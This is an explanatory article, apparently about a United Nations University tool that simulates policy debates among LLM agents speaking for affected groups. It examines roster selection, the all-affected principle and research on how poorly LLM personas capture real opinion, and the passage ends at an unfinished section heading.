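# KITA AI: the United Nations University's tool for simulated policy debate

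## What KITA AI is and who built it

KITA AI is a software tool that simulates debates about policy problems. The United Nations University presented it with AI Singapore and the University of Pretoria in October 2026. A user, such as a government official, describes a problem in writing. The tool assembles a panel of AI speakers, gives each one the identity and values of a group that the policy would affect, and runs a debate among them. The user then gets a report on where the groups disagree and why, and on how each proposal scores against the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) and other value systems. The SDGs are 17 goals, such as ending poverty and protecting the oceans, that UN member states adopted in 2015 and aim to meet by 2030.

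The speakers are large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write replies to instructions. An LLM becomes an agent once someone gives it a role, instructions and a task to carry out over several steps. Many people use "agent" for something more powerful. The United Nations University blog post *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom*, for example, uses the word for systems that plan, use tools, open files, keep a memory and act across digital environments. The agents on KITA AI's panel have the narrower job of arguing in character. Each is instructed to speak for a persona, which is a description of a person or group, with demographic traits and values. A persona might be a paragraph about a 45-year-old man who drives a motorcycle taxi, supports four relatives and distrusts the government, but no such man takes part in the debate.

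KITA AI's makers complain that earlier decision tools tend to produce a single recommendation even when they start from several value systems. If the parties in a KITA AI debate still disagree at the end, which the makers call non-convergence, the tool reports the disagreement and each side's reasons instead of a single recommendation, and leaves the official to choose between the proposals.

### The makers and the name

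The United Nations University (UNU) is the research and postgraduate teaching arm of the UN, a network of institutes with headquarters in Tokyo. Its institute in Macau designed and developed KITA AI with AI Singapore and the University of Pretoria, according to the project page, UNU's *KITA AI*. AI Singapore, which dates from May 2017, links Singapore's research institutions with its AI start-ups and companies. Pretoria's connection to the project is through Data Science for Social Impact, a computer science research group led by Vukosi Marivate, one of KITA AI's authors. The group works on data science for society and on language processing for local languages. Its language work is relevant because KITA AI is meant to speak for people all over the world, while LLMs train mostly on English text that many of those people had no part in writing. The programme of a conference session chaired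 by another KITA AI author, Georgina Curto, lists her as senior researcher and team lead at the Macau institute (UNU's *AI and Sustainable Development Policymaking*).

*Kita* is the Indonesian word for "we" that includes the person addressed, unlike *kami*, which excludes them. The United Nations University based a motto, "For All, With All", on this inclusive meaning, and wants the tool to keep a majority's consensus from erasing vulnerable or minority voices. The Indonesian name also reflects some of the demand for the project, since the makers connect the project with needs that Indonesian policymakers had voiced.

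Azhar reported in *Indonesia to use agentic AI for smarter, faster policy analysis* that Indonesia's Ministry of State Secretariat plans to use agents to prepare analysis for the president and vice-president, which its staff have so far done by hand. The ministry's head of data, Gogor Oko Nurharyoko, gave the national free-meals programme as an example. Progress reports on it move slowly through the bureaucracy, while citizens post about their meals every hour. Agents could filter and check those posts and turn them into recommendations. The plan has no known link to KITA AI, whose agents simulate what a certain kind of citizen might say instead of analysing what actual citizens wrote.

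People at UNU had been considering the idea of letting AI speak for absent people for at least two years. In July 2024 a working group at a UNU expert meeting in Bonn discussed synthetic users, minority positions and how to judge arguments made on behalf of unheard stakeholders. Curto was one of the invited panellists. The following March she, Teresa Farinha, Serge Stinckwich and Jaimee Stuart made the case in a UNU blog post, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Inclusive Participation in Policy Decision Making*. They wrote that only 17% of the SDG targets were on track, partly because governments had treated the targets one at a time although progress on one often hinders progress on another. Computer models can help to trace such trade-offs, but they depend on data that often leave out migrant workers, linguistic minorities and other marginal groups. The post proposed creating "virtual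 representations" of the excluded groups and bringing their perspectives into the decision. It drew on an essay in which Angela Aristidou and Konstantin Scheuermann had asked whether AI could speak for future generations.

That argument has a gap, because an AI system has little to go on when it represents a group missing from its training data. Curto and her co-authors partly saw this, so they wrote that the method is truly inclusive only if stakeholders and subject experts take part, the use of AI is transparent, and the people involved understand AI and data. KITA AI's design does a good deal to make the use of AI transparent. But no stage of the tool requires a member of an affected group to be present, so whether stakeholders and experts take part depends on the government that uses it.

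UNU's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warned in *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility* on 13 October 2026 that models trained mainly on data from wealthy societies may represent other languages, cultures and institutions inadequately. KITA AI uses general-purpose LLMs to generate its voices, so the warning applies to it directly.

The United Nations University says KITA AI is for UN member states and the general public. A citizen at home will find it harder to tell a sound argument from a fluent one than a ministry will, because a ministry has economists who can check a claim about fuel prices and regional offices that know the fishing villages. The University also calls KITA AI the "inaugural launch" in what it terms a Frontier Agentic Ecosystem for the SDGs, which suggests that more such tools will follow.

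### From a question to a report

The following case is invented to illustrate the tool. A government finds its fuel subsidy too expensive. Proposal P ends the subsidy and pays cash transfers to households. Proposal Q keeps the subsidy but caps the litres each household may buy at the subsidised price. The personas and arguments attached to the case are also illustrations, not KITA AI output.

Neither proposal is obviously kinder. A family without a vehicle uses little fuel and could benefit from P if it is on the government's payment register. Under Q, a motorcycle-taxi driver might use up a household's monthly ration in the first week. A fishing crew buys diesel for a boat, and a cap per household may not specify how much the crew is entitled to.

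KITA AI handles such a problem in stages called modules, each with a defined input and output. Every run requires the Agent Builder, the Debate Engine and the Report Engine. The Contextualizer and the Simulator are optional, although the University's public workflow chart shows all five modules in one line.

Suppose that an official enters the choice between P and Q and includes all five. The Contextualizer first gathers local data and sources, which here might include pump prices, household budgets and the coverage of the welfare register. The Agent Builder uses this material to construct the roster, the set of personas that will debate this problem. It does this automatically, so the official does not have to list the affected groups. In the Debate Engine the agents put forward proposals, question one another's arguments, cite sources and raise objections. An agent for the fishing crew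 might object that Q ignores boats and propose a separate diesel allowance, which neither P nor Q contains. The Simulator then estimates what the proposals would do. The University's chart says that it tests "real-world impacts", but these are estimates made before any policy takes effect. Last, the Report Engine assesses the proposals against the SDGs and local ethical frameworks. P might score well on public finances and emissions and badly on the short-term cost of living, and the report is meant to show both results and which groups each would affect.

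Because the stages run in sequence, early mistakes affect later stages. If the Agent Builder leaves the fishing crew off the roster, no agent has the task of objecting on the crew's behalf. The objection may then be missing from the debate, but the report will still look complete, and an official who reads only the final scores will have no way to notice. The choice of roster is therefore at least as important as the quality of the debate, and someone who knows the country has good reason to inspect the list of personas before reading anything else.

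The transcript, a shared record that every module reads and adds to, makes such an inspection possible. A reader who doubts a score can use it to trace the score to the argument behind it, then to the persona that made the argument, and then to whatever source the Contextualizer supplied. The United Nations University says human supervisors can also change the inputs at any time, so the official could read the roster, see that the boats are missing, and add them.

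Each module also accepts plugins, which are interchangeable ways of doing its job. One plugin for the Debate Engine could run a fixed number of rounds, and another could let the agents continue until none has a new objection. As long as both return output in a form the next module accepts, the rest of the system doesn't have to change. This is the design's most useful feature for researchers, who can hold the roster and scoring fixed, change only the debate format, and see what difference it makes.

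KITA AI can also run on any LLM, because it sends its requests through OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many companies' LLMs through one interface. A government therefore need not commit to one supplier, and it could run the fuel case twice on different models. If the taxi driver's agent favoured P on one model and Q on the other, the official would learn how the models differ but very little about taxi drivers. A practical drawback is that a ministry entering a confidential draft sends it through an outside company to whichever firm runs the model.

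KITA AI is hard to evaluate as a whole because several plugins per module and a free choice of LLM make many different systems possible. A test of one combination would support conclusions about that combination and perhaps similar ones. Anyone who reports a result therefore needs to name the plugins and model used.

Users work with KITA AI through a graphical interface. It offers precomputed runs, which are completed debates that a visitor can open and read at once. These are useful because a debate among many agents requires a long series of LLM calls, each of which takes time and costs money. Precomputed runs are a quick way to learn what the output looks like, but they are weaker evidence of how a new run on an unfamiliar problem would turn out. The interface also has a Module Lab for working on individual modules.

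### SDG Chat and earlier simulated debates

At almost the same time, on 1 October 2026, the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs introduced another AI tool for the SDGs, a chatbot called SDG Chat that answers questions about sustainable development. It draws on more than 800 UN publications and the department's websites, and can reply in the six official UN languages, according to the United Nations' *New SDG Chat launched to empower global engagement on sustainable development* (2026). The department built it with the UN's technology office and the consulting firm Accenture, and offers it as a guide to the official publications, not a substitute for them.

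The two tools share a subject and an organisation, but their outputs need different kinds of checking. If a user asks SDG Chat what the department has published about fuel subsidies, they can check the answer against the publications. KITA AI's central output cannot be checked against a document in this way. The price of diesel that an agent cites may be checkable, but the claim that fishing crews would reject Q is a prediction about people, and checking it requires asking fishing crews or finding a good survey that has asked them. An official who trusts SDG Chat because its answers can be traced to UN reports does not have the same reason to trust a simulated debate that carries the same emblem.

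KITA AI is also not the first system to make personas deliberate. *Plurals* (2024) presents a public Python library in which agents deliberate within a structure that the user can customise, overseen by moderators. Users can draw the personas from government datasets so that together they represent a national population. This gives the personas a firmer basis than having an LLM imagine the affected groups, although the data determine only who the speakers are, and the LLM still supplies what they say. KITA AI's novelty is in how it combines features. It proposes the affected groups itself, treats continuing disagreement as a finding, scores the proposals against the SDGs, and provides all of this through an interface that officials can use without writing code.

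### What remains undocumented

The makers have published no accuracy figures, so nobody outside the project can say how often the Agent Builder finds the groups that matter, how closely an agent's position matches the views of the people it represents, or whether the scores predict anything. The United Nations University lists validation against historical scenarios among the features. This is backtesting, which means running the tool on a past case with only the information available then and comparing its result with what happened. The feature is welcome, but outsiders would still need the results of such tests to judge the tool's accuracy.

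It is also unclear how KITA AI has been used. The University has described the intended users, and a video on the project page introduces the tool to them, but no government is publicly known to have made a decision with its help. The Macau institute clearly wants to keep the tool visible. By 27 November 2026, when the institute published *Four Youth Teams Recognised at the AI for SDGs*, a United Nations University news item about a student competition, its website menu listed KITA AI next to its conferences and book series.

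## Choosing which groups are represented

The Agent Builder draws up the roster from the official's written scenario and anything the Contextualizer has added. In the plugin the makers have built, an LLM proposes the relevant demographic axes, which are the traits on which the affected people differ. For the fuel subsidy, it might propose income, location and livelihood. The LLM also proposes a value system for each persona, so one agent might argue from fairness between households and another from the state's duty to keep its budget sound. A finished persona combines a position on each axis with a value system. For example, it could be a poor motorcycle-taxi driver in the capital who cares most about fairness.

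A user can supply the axes and value systems instead. Neither method is neutral. An LLM is likely to favour groups that are often mentioned in writing about fuel prices, and a ministry is likely to list groups that are already in contact with it. An official with time for both could write a list, then run the Agent Builder and closely examine any group that appears in only one of the two.

The United Nations University's system paper requires a roster to include at least the prominent conflicting voices. That is a lower standard than the project page's promise to protect vulnerable and minority voices. In a fuel dispute, car owners and taxi unions are prominent because they can block roads. A fishing crew on a distant island may have no prominence but a stronger objection to proposal Q than they do.

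### Gaps in the sources

The optional Contextualizer searches the web and adds what it finds to the scenario before the Agent Builder starts. The makers suggest that other plugins could query chosen databases, run statistics on data the user provides, or read debate forums for a fuller picture of public opinion.

This helps where the LLM knows little about a country, but it also carries gaps in the sources into the roster. Suppose the national household survey counts cars and motorcycles but not boats, the capital's newspapers cover every taxi strike, and the fishing association has no website. A search on the fuel subsidy then returns a great deal about taxis and nothing about boats. The LLM uses this material to propose livelihoods, so it may never suggest fishing.

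Extra material can also narrow an LLM's list of affected groups. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave LLMs 644 records of AI policies and a fixed list of 12 broad categories, such as model developers, and asked which categories each policy affected. With the policy text alone, Qwen2.5-72B found 90% of the affected categories and DeepSeek-V3 found 69%. When the researchers added similar earlier policies to the prompt, the figures fell to 79% and 52%. The models' overall scores rose slightly because they also named fewer wrong categories. This trade-off is bad for a roster, since an official can remove an unnecessary persona much more easily than notice a missing one.

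The 90% also overstates how well the model identified affected categories. Le and colleagues' overall score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where R is the share of affected categories that the model found and P is the share of its choices that were right. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.40, so with R at 0.90, P was about 0.26. The model found most of the affected categories by choosing a great many, and roughly three in four of its choices were wrong.

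These models are older than those KITA AI can now use, and some of the reference answers came from another LLM's reading of expert analyses. But the test was easier than the Agent Builder's task, because the models chose from an existing list. On a longer list of 34 roles, a single LLM that surveyed all the roles at once did better than separate agents that each judged whether the policy affected its own role, which supports the Agent Builder's general approach.

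### Why a missing voice stays missing

The makers' claim that "a missing voice cannot be recovered downstream" is slightly too strong, although no later module adds a persona. A taxi driver's agent might mention boats while attacking Q, which would put the point in the transcript. But that agent has no instructions to press the point, and little reason to defend it if another agent answers badly. An official who notices the gap can also add the persona and run the debate again. A missing voice is therefore permanently lost only if nobody notices, which is quite likely when the same thin sources have shaped both the roster and the official's understanding of the problem.

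### Who counts as affected

To judge whether a roster is complete, an official needs to know who belongs on it. KITA AI's makers call the personas stakeholders. A stakeholder is a person or group with something to gain or lose from a decision, however few they are. By contrast, a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery is meant to be a cross-section of the population, so larger groups get more seats. Elected representatives get their authority from voters, who can take it away. Experts contribute knowledge and may have nothing at stake. Fishing crews and salaried workers may have one seat each on a KITA AI roster whatever their numbers, so if four of six personas favour a proposal, the official still doesn't know whether most of the country does.

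Stakeholders are hard to list in full. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an LLM that helps doctors write clinical notes but also affects patients, and perhaps relatives, insurers and hospital administrators. The paper recommends identifying the most consequential indirect stakeholders early and involving them throughout the design.

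Democratic theory offers a more demanding standard, the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its best-known modern form. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) reports that Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, and that he saw at once how widely it might apply. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

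Philosophers call the question of who should have a say in a decision the boundary problem. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini describes three rival answers: everyone affected by the decision (the all-affected principle), those subject to it, or those who share national, social or cultural ties.

Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected answer has a peculiar difficulty, because who is affected depends on which options are considered and which one wins. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates this with two options, one that would change only person A's situation and one that would change only person B's. If a decision belongs to the people it actually changes, nobody can identify them until it has been made. Including both A and B seems right, since either might be affected. But if possible effects count, the list of people to include has no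 natural end, because the money or time that any decision uses could have gone to someone else. Goodin accepted that this would, in principle, "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

Lagerspetz objects that a principle which includes everybody cannot draw a boundary. It also gives no guidance on who should decide if all of humanity cannot, since it doesn't follow that a nation should decide instead of a village. He also worries that including too many people could let a million unaffected voters control the affairs of a thousand affected people. Goodin had answered that the unaffected would vote at random and cancel one another out, but Lagerspetz points out that real people vote on prejudices and trivial interests. KITA AI's agents have no binding vote, so a superfluous persona does less harm, though it takes up a place in the debate and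 lengthens the transcript.

The dependence on options is a more serious problem for the tool, because its agents make new proposals during the debate, after the Agent Builder has closed the roster. Suppose one agent suggests keeping the fuel subsidy and paying for it out of the road budget. Villages that have waited ten years for a paved road would now have a lot to lose, but no persona represents them. The obvious remedy is to run the Agent Builder again on the proposals from the first debate and see whether the roster changes.

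An official can do this without solving the boundary problem. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a "tripwire" that gives a reason to investigate when a decision harms the important interests of someone who has no influence over it. A group that appears only in the second roster is a good candidate for investigation.

### Thirty-six profiles and six seats

Even after the axes are settled, there are far more profiles than seats. For example, three income levels (low, middle and high), three locations (the capital, the inland countryside and the coast) and four livelihoods (salaried work, motorcycle taxis, farming and fishing) give 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 profiles. A debate among 36 agents would be slow and expensive. If the roster has six seats, there are 1,947,792 ways to fill them with different profiles, and each one leaves 30 profiles out.

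Six well-chosen personas can include every income level, location and livelihood at least once, so the roster looks complete when each axis is checked separately, but it will still miss many combinations. Location and livelihood alone form 12 pairs, and six personas can cover at most half of them. If the only farmer on the roster lives inland, a coastal farmer who runs a diesel pump is not represented, even if another persona lives on the coast. Some missing combinations do no harm because few people fit them, such as rich motorcycle taxi drivers.

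A tempting way to shorten the list is to drop an axis.

| Axis dropped | Profiles left | Most that six seats can cover | Example of a conflict that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 17% | |
| Income | 12 | 50% | A boat owner and a deckhand |
| Location | 12 | 50% | A taxi driver in the capital and one on an island where fuel is scarce |
| Livelihood | 9 | 67% | A fishing crew and a hotel cleaner, both poor and on the coast |

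Removing an axis improves coverage but makes the debate worse. Without the livelihood axis, the fishing crew and the hotel cleaner become one persona, a poor household on the coast. The crew needs cheap diesel, while the cleaner has no vehicle and would rather have the cash that P offers. An agent that speaks for both may take a lukewarm position that neither holds. An axis is therefore worth keeping if people who differ only on that axis would want different things from the proposals.

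The official still has to choose six profiles. Choosing by size would favour salaried workers and farmers, and choosing by need would favour the poorest. The makers emphasise conflicting voices, which favours the groups that disagree most. This makes the debate informative but may make the country look more divided than it is.

Public comments on US regulations show how much a debate can lose when one group is left out. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, sorted these comments by type of sender and main concern. Safety risks, such as accidents at work, were the main concern in 39% of labour unions' comments, but in no more than 2.3% of comments from any of the other six types of sender. Industry wrote mostly about costs and law firms mostly about legal authority. If a roster included industry, lawyers and environmental campaigners but no unions, they could have a lively debate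 about a factory rule and hardly mention safety.

Adding personas brings in more of what real people say. Spangher and colleagues had GPT-5 comment on proposed rules from 558 rulemakings, first without a persona and then as seven kinds of stakeholder, whose comments they pooled. The share of real commenters' claims that GPT-5 also made rose from 38% to 60%. Most of the gain came from volume, since runs with personas typically produced three to six times as many claims. With or without personas, only about a fifth of GPT-5's claims matched a real one. Adding personas is therefore a rather inefficient way to find missing objections, and these results don't show whether each persona represents its group accurately.

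### Four hard cases

Future generations will live with the emissions from today's fuel, so they have a strong claim to be represented. Lagerspetz places them outside the all-affected principle because people who do not yet exist cannot take part or authorise anyone to speak for them. He allows that a surrogate who speaks for their interests might still improve the decision. KITA AI could include such a persona, and in the fuel case it probably should, since the debate might otherwise be only about this year's prices. But the Contextualizer can find only what present-day campaigners and economists write about future people, and these writers disagree about how heavily to weigh distant harms, so "advocate for future generations" would be a more accurate name for the persona than "future citizen".

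A minority within a minority is easier to overlook. Suppose one persona speaks for the fishing community, where most boat owners belong to the main coastal group and many deckhands to a smaller one. A diesel allowance for registered owners would satisfy the owners but might bring the deckhands nothing. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, illustrates how such groups are combined into one role. GPT-4 initially proposed a large number of stakeholder roles, and the researchers settled on four for each subject. For disease diagnosis, these were the patient, marginalised patient groups, the developer and the healthcare institution. All the marginalised groups therefore shared one role, while the developer had its own. Any group can be divided further, so an official needs a rule for when to stop. A reasonable one is to split a group only when a proposal would treat its parts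 differently. Under this rule, the deckhands would need their own persona as soon as someone proposed the owners' allowance.

People in a neighbouring country can also depend on a fuel subsidy, if traders carry the cheap fuel across the border. Ending the subsidy under P would raise prices in that country's border towns. The all-affected principle gives those towns a say, while a rule based on subjection to the government's authority does not. Fung and Gray discuss a similar but larger case from a novel, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet and worsens the weather in some other countries, whose people have no democratic way to influence the project. A ministry answers to its own citizens and may see no reason to include foreigners, but adding a simulated neighbour takes very little effort, gives it no vote, and could help the ministry foresee a diplomatic quarrel.

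The most awkward case is a group whose existence is politically disputed. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) uses Northern Ireland to show that the boundary problem is practical as well as philosophical, because a democratic settlement there first requires deciding whose approval counts. KITA AI would face a similar problem when a government denies that some of its residents are a distinct people. Official statistics may have no entry for them, while a web search turns up bitter disagreement. Either naming the group on the roster or leaving it off takes a side, and the person editing the roster may work for the government that denies the group exists. One partial solution is to describe the persona by circumstances, for example as a family in the northern hills without identity papers, whom the payment register does not cover. This brings the family's problem with P into the debate but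 leaves out its demand for recognition, which it may care about more.

### Skewed attendance in a transit simulation

The people who attend real public meetings tend to be older, richer and more likely to own a car than their neighbours, and nobody can rerun a hearing with a different audience to see what would change. Cho and Wu (2026), in *AGORA*, ran that experiment in simulation. They took two standard test networks from transit research, one with 15 nodes and one with 30, and had an LLM planner design 12 routes for each. They changed only the audience and kept travel demand the same.

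Cho and Wu created 64 personas and selected eight for each meeting according to one of eight attendance profiles. One profile was representative, and others favoured groups such as affluent older residents, car owners or people who depend on public transport. In each round the planner proposed routes, a program calculated costs and service quality, the eight personas criticised the plan and voted, and the planner revised it. Each run lasted up to eight rounds and used GPT-4.1-mini as the LLM. Half the runs also imposed acceptance tests, which Cho and Wu call governance gates. To pass, a plan needed an average vote of at least 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, could leave no more than 20% of travel demand unserved, and had to keep differences between demographic groups within set limits. Cho and Wu ran each combination with ten random seeds.

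Even the representative meetings only roughly matched the income mix of the 64 personas. To match it, about 16% of their seats would have had to go to personas from a different income group, compared with 45% for the meetings of transit-dependent residents. A KITA AI roster of six would also be only roughly representative.

Attendance made little difference to the typical plan. On the smaller network, with the acceptance tests in place, the median passenger cost ranged only from 16.71 to 17.20 across the eight profiles. Cho and Wu found no statistically significant effect of attendance on either network, although ten seeds per profile could easily be too few to detect a modest one. There was slight evidence that balanced attendance helps. Without the acceptance tests, representative meetings on the smaller network had the lowest passenger costs in bad runs (the 90th percentile) and the smallest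 gaps between groups.

The control runs give no evidence that deliberation cancels out a skewed audience. In those runs no persona spoke, and a formula chose an existing plan according to the meeting's combined preferences. It chose the same plan for all eight audiences, so attendance had no effect, whereas it had a small effect when the personas deliberated. On the smaller network, deliberation also changed the plans, cutting the operator's costs by more than half while the share of trips without a transfer fell from 99% to around 79%.

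The acceptance tests did more to offset skewed attendance. On the smaller network, they narrowed the differences between profiles and left the typical plan almost unchanged. On the larger network, the same thresholds rejected at least half the runs under every profile and did not narrow the differences, so a planner would have to reset them for each city. Cho and Wu present the study as a sensitivity analysis and do not claim to reproduce real meetings. The weak effect of attendance may also mean that the single LLM wrote similar criticisms whichever residents it was simulating.

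The simulation had a safeguard that KITA AI's required modules lack. Its program scored every plan against the travel demand of the whole network, so riders whom nobody at the meeting represented still counted when a plan left them without a service. A KITA AI plugin could do something similar for the fuel subsidy by estimating each proposal's effect on every household in the national survey, including those with no matching persona on the roster, but the survey would first need to count boats.

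## How well a language model speaks for a group

The agent representing the fishing crew may argue for something that few people in fishing want. Even if it takes the side that the group favours on average, it might not show how much opinions within the group vary. It might also reproduce that variation over many runs but defend its side with reasons that no member would give.

An LLM can identify a group's majority view but understate how much its members disagree. Suppose that 60% of motorcycle-taxi drivers prefer proposal Q, which caps the subsidised litres, and 40% prefer P, which replaces the subsidy with cash. An official has an LLM answer as a driver a thousand times and gets 950 answers for Q and 50 for P. The official would correctly conclude that most drivers prefer Q, but would wrongly think they were almost unanimous. Two real drivers chosen at random would disagree 48% of the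 time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while two simulated drivers would disagree only 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05).

Combining the results with those of a second group can hide the error. Suppose there are as many salaried workers as drivers, that 40% of them prefer Q, and that the LLM exaggerates their majority in the same way, so that only 5% of the simulated workers prefer Q. Support for Q across both groups is then 50% in both reality and the simulation, even though the gap between the groups is 20 points in reality and 90 in the simulation.

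Neither calculation includes the reasons for a driver's preference. One driver may prefer Q because she works part-time and the ration is enough for her. Another may prefer Q because he doubts that the government will pay the cash, and he would switch to P if the first payments arrived on time. A ministry that knows only that both prefer Q cannot tell which of them it could persuade.

### Silicon samples and missing minorities

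In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues argued that a language model could simulate survey respondents. They took real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, and turned each person's race, age, party and other traits into a first-person backstory. GPT-3 then answered as that person, for example by predicting a vote. The totals for these "silicon samples" resembled the real totals within groups such as the supporters of one party. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, object that this comparison checks accuracy only for the fairly broad groups the researchers chose.

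Li and colleagues used the same survey to study 395 much narrower groups, each a combination of sex, race, education and religion. They gave GPT-4 and three Llama models a persona for each group and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer to a question on abortion and one on unauthorised immigrants. On abortion, a single answer had more than 95% support in 40% of the real groups and 80% of GPT-4's simulated groups. On immigration, the figures were 30% of the real groups and nearly all of GPT-4's. The real figures are probably too high, because dividing 6,475 respondents into 395 groups leaves some groups with very few members, and a group with one member always shows 100% support for one answer. The models may therefore have understated disagreement even more than the comparison suggests.

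"Das Man" in the title is Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" in "they say". Li and colleagues think LLMs speak for this "they" because repeating the majority view is the best way to guess a stranger's opinion. If a share *p* of a group holds an opinion and the model expresses it with probability *q*, the model matches a random member with probability *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). For the taxi drivers, a faithful copy with *q* = 0.6 would match 52% of the time, the distorted version with *q* = 0.95 would match 59%, and a model that always chose Q would match 60%.

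A high match rate can therefore be a sign of the problem. On the immigration question, GPT-4 scored 0.55, while a perfect copy of the survey's distribution would have scored 0.45.

The argument does not fully explain how LLMs come to do this. In the first stage of training, developers usually score an LLM by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next word, and that score is best when *q* equals *p*. The later stage, in which developers train the model to give answers that people approve of, is a more likely cause.

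A separate problem was that the overall answer changed when the personas became more detailed. When the personas specified sex, race and education, GPT-4's most common answer was that a woman should always be able to choose an abortion. When Li and colleagues added religion and combined the results, the most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. In a real survey, the subgroups add up to the whole, so dividing respondents by religion doesn't change the overall result. An official who adds another trait to the personas in a KITA AI roster could change which policy the country seems to favor, without any new information about the country.

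LLMs also gave less varied answers than people when they could respond in their own words instead of choosing from a list. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four LLMs with 3,200 people in the United States across 16 identities, such as Black women, millennials and people with impaired vision. The researchers collected 100 answers per identity and question from each source. Almost every measure of diversity was lower for the LLMs. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three.

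### 640 simulated Koreans

Those experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and almost all the evidence came from the United States. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with six newer models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers drew 640 personas from a collection of synthetic Korean profiles, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and had each persona choose between two positions on eight policy questions. The real answers came from two national surveys. The table gives GPT-6-sol's results for five of the questions and its average error for all eight.

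| Position chosen | Real Koreans | Full persona | Demographics only | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 68% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% | 38% | 18% |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 70% | 97% | 89% | 1% |
| Flexible work before higher parental-leave pay | 61% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tax breaks before cash for families | 56% | 11% | 15% | 0% |
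| Average error, eight questions | | 31 points | 30 points | 41 points |

Jang and colleagues compared six models with the surveys group by group, and all six missed by 23 to 31 points on average. Without personas, the average error was 41 points. The four demographic traits in the personas account for the whole improvement, and adding a full life story did not reduce the error further.

The personas matched the spread of real opinions less well than the averages. When GPT-6-sol answered the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people with the same traits. The personas also failed to predict how demographic groups differ. In 110 comparisons between groups, they got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties.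 For example, personas aged 60 and over were the least keen on environmental penalties, but real people of that age were slightly keener than those under 30.

Jang and colleagues then had the personas deliberate. Six agents, three on each side of a question, each spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything said so far. The exchange looked like a good discussion. The agents responded to one another more as the rounds went on, they nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides.

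In a control experiment, the researchers ran the same agents again as "sealed monologues", in which each agent could see only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion as when they debated each other, so those conversions came mostly from the agents' own statements. When the researchers restated an agent's starting position in one line of the prompt, far fewer agents changed position. The set-up can therefore make an agent change its position or keep it, which is a problem for any tool that reports the parties' final positions.

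Jang and colleagues ran a harder test based on a real event, a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens that considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they built 498 agents from the records of actual respondents, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. Before any discussion, 57% of the real panel wanted to resume, while the agents' figure ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model. After the panel studied the arguments and deliberated for three days, 59% wanted to resume, but all six models ended with a majority for halting construction.

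The agents had only three short rounds, while the real participants had a three-day session with experts and moderators, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. Ignorance of the outcome cannot explain the failure, because every model gave the right result when the researchers asked about it directly. The models did better at comparing groups. Where real groups clearly differed over the reactors, the models usually identified the one more in favour, perhaps because these personas included a political party.

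### When a persona becomes a caricature

Using a more forceful prompt to fix a bland persona can go too far and produce an agent that decides everything on the basis of a single trait.

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built agents from US survey respondents and let them share posts and follow one another on a simulated version of Twitter. Each full persona included whom the respondent loved and hated, which party they supported and how they had voted. With these personas, the network split almost completely along party lines. When the researchers deleted the explicitly partisan statements but kept each person's ideology and main political concerns, ties between the parties rose towards the level in real Twitter networks. In one real network from 2012, a third of liberal users followed conservatives and a fifth of conservatives followed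 liberals.

Adding more detail did not have the same effect. The polarisation stayed when Michailidis and colleagues also gave the agents non-political preferences. They suspect that the problem arises when survey answers are turned into prompts. A survey records what a person thinks about a question but seldom how much the person cares, whereas every line in a prompt works as a standing instruction. A taxi driver who says in a survey that he distrusts the government may rarely think about it, but an agent told that it distrusts the government could bring this up in an argument about engine sizes.

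*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured how common such exaggeration is by comparing four LLMs' answers with a US survey and a survey of values in 63 countries. It calculated how much of the variation in answers a person's group explained. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67% in the simulated answers. The models exaggerated the effect of identity for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models did so at least as much as the smallest.

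Chen and colleagues also compared the LLMs with a simple lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with the same traits. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple method, and on the international survey the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. But they reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well, much as in the example of the drivers and the salaried workers.

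The simulation's errors do practical harm when someone uses it to choose between groups. When models were tested on identifying the group most in favour of something, they chose the wrong group in 50 to 72% of cases. A ministry that wanted to know who would suffer most from ending the fuel subsidy would be asking a similar question.

### Reasons that members would recognise

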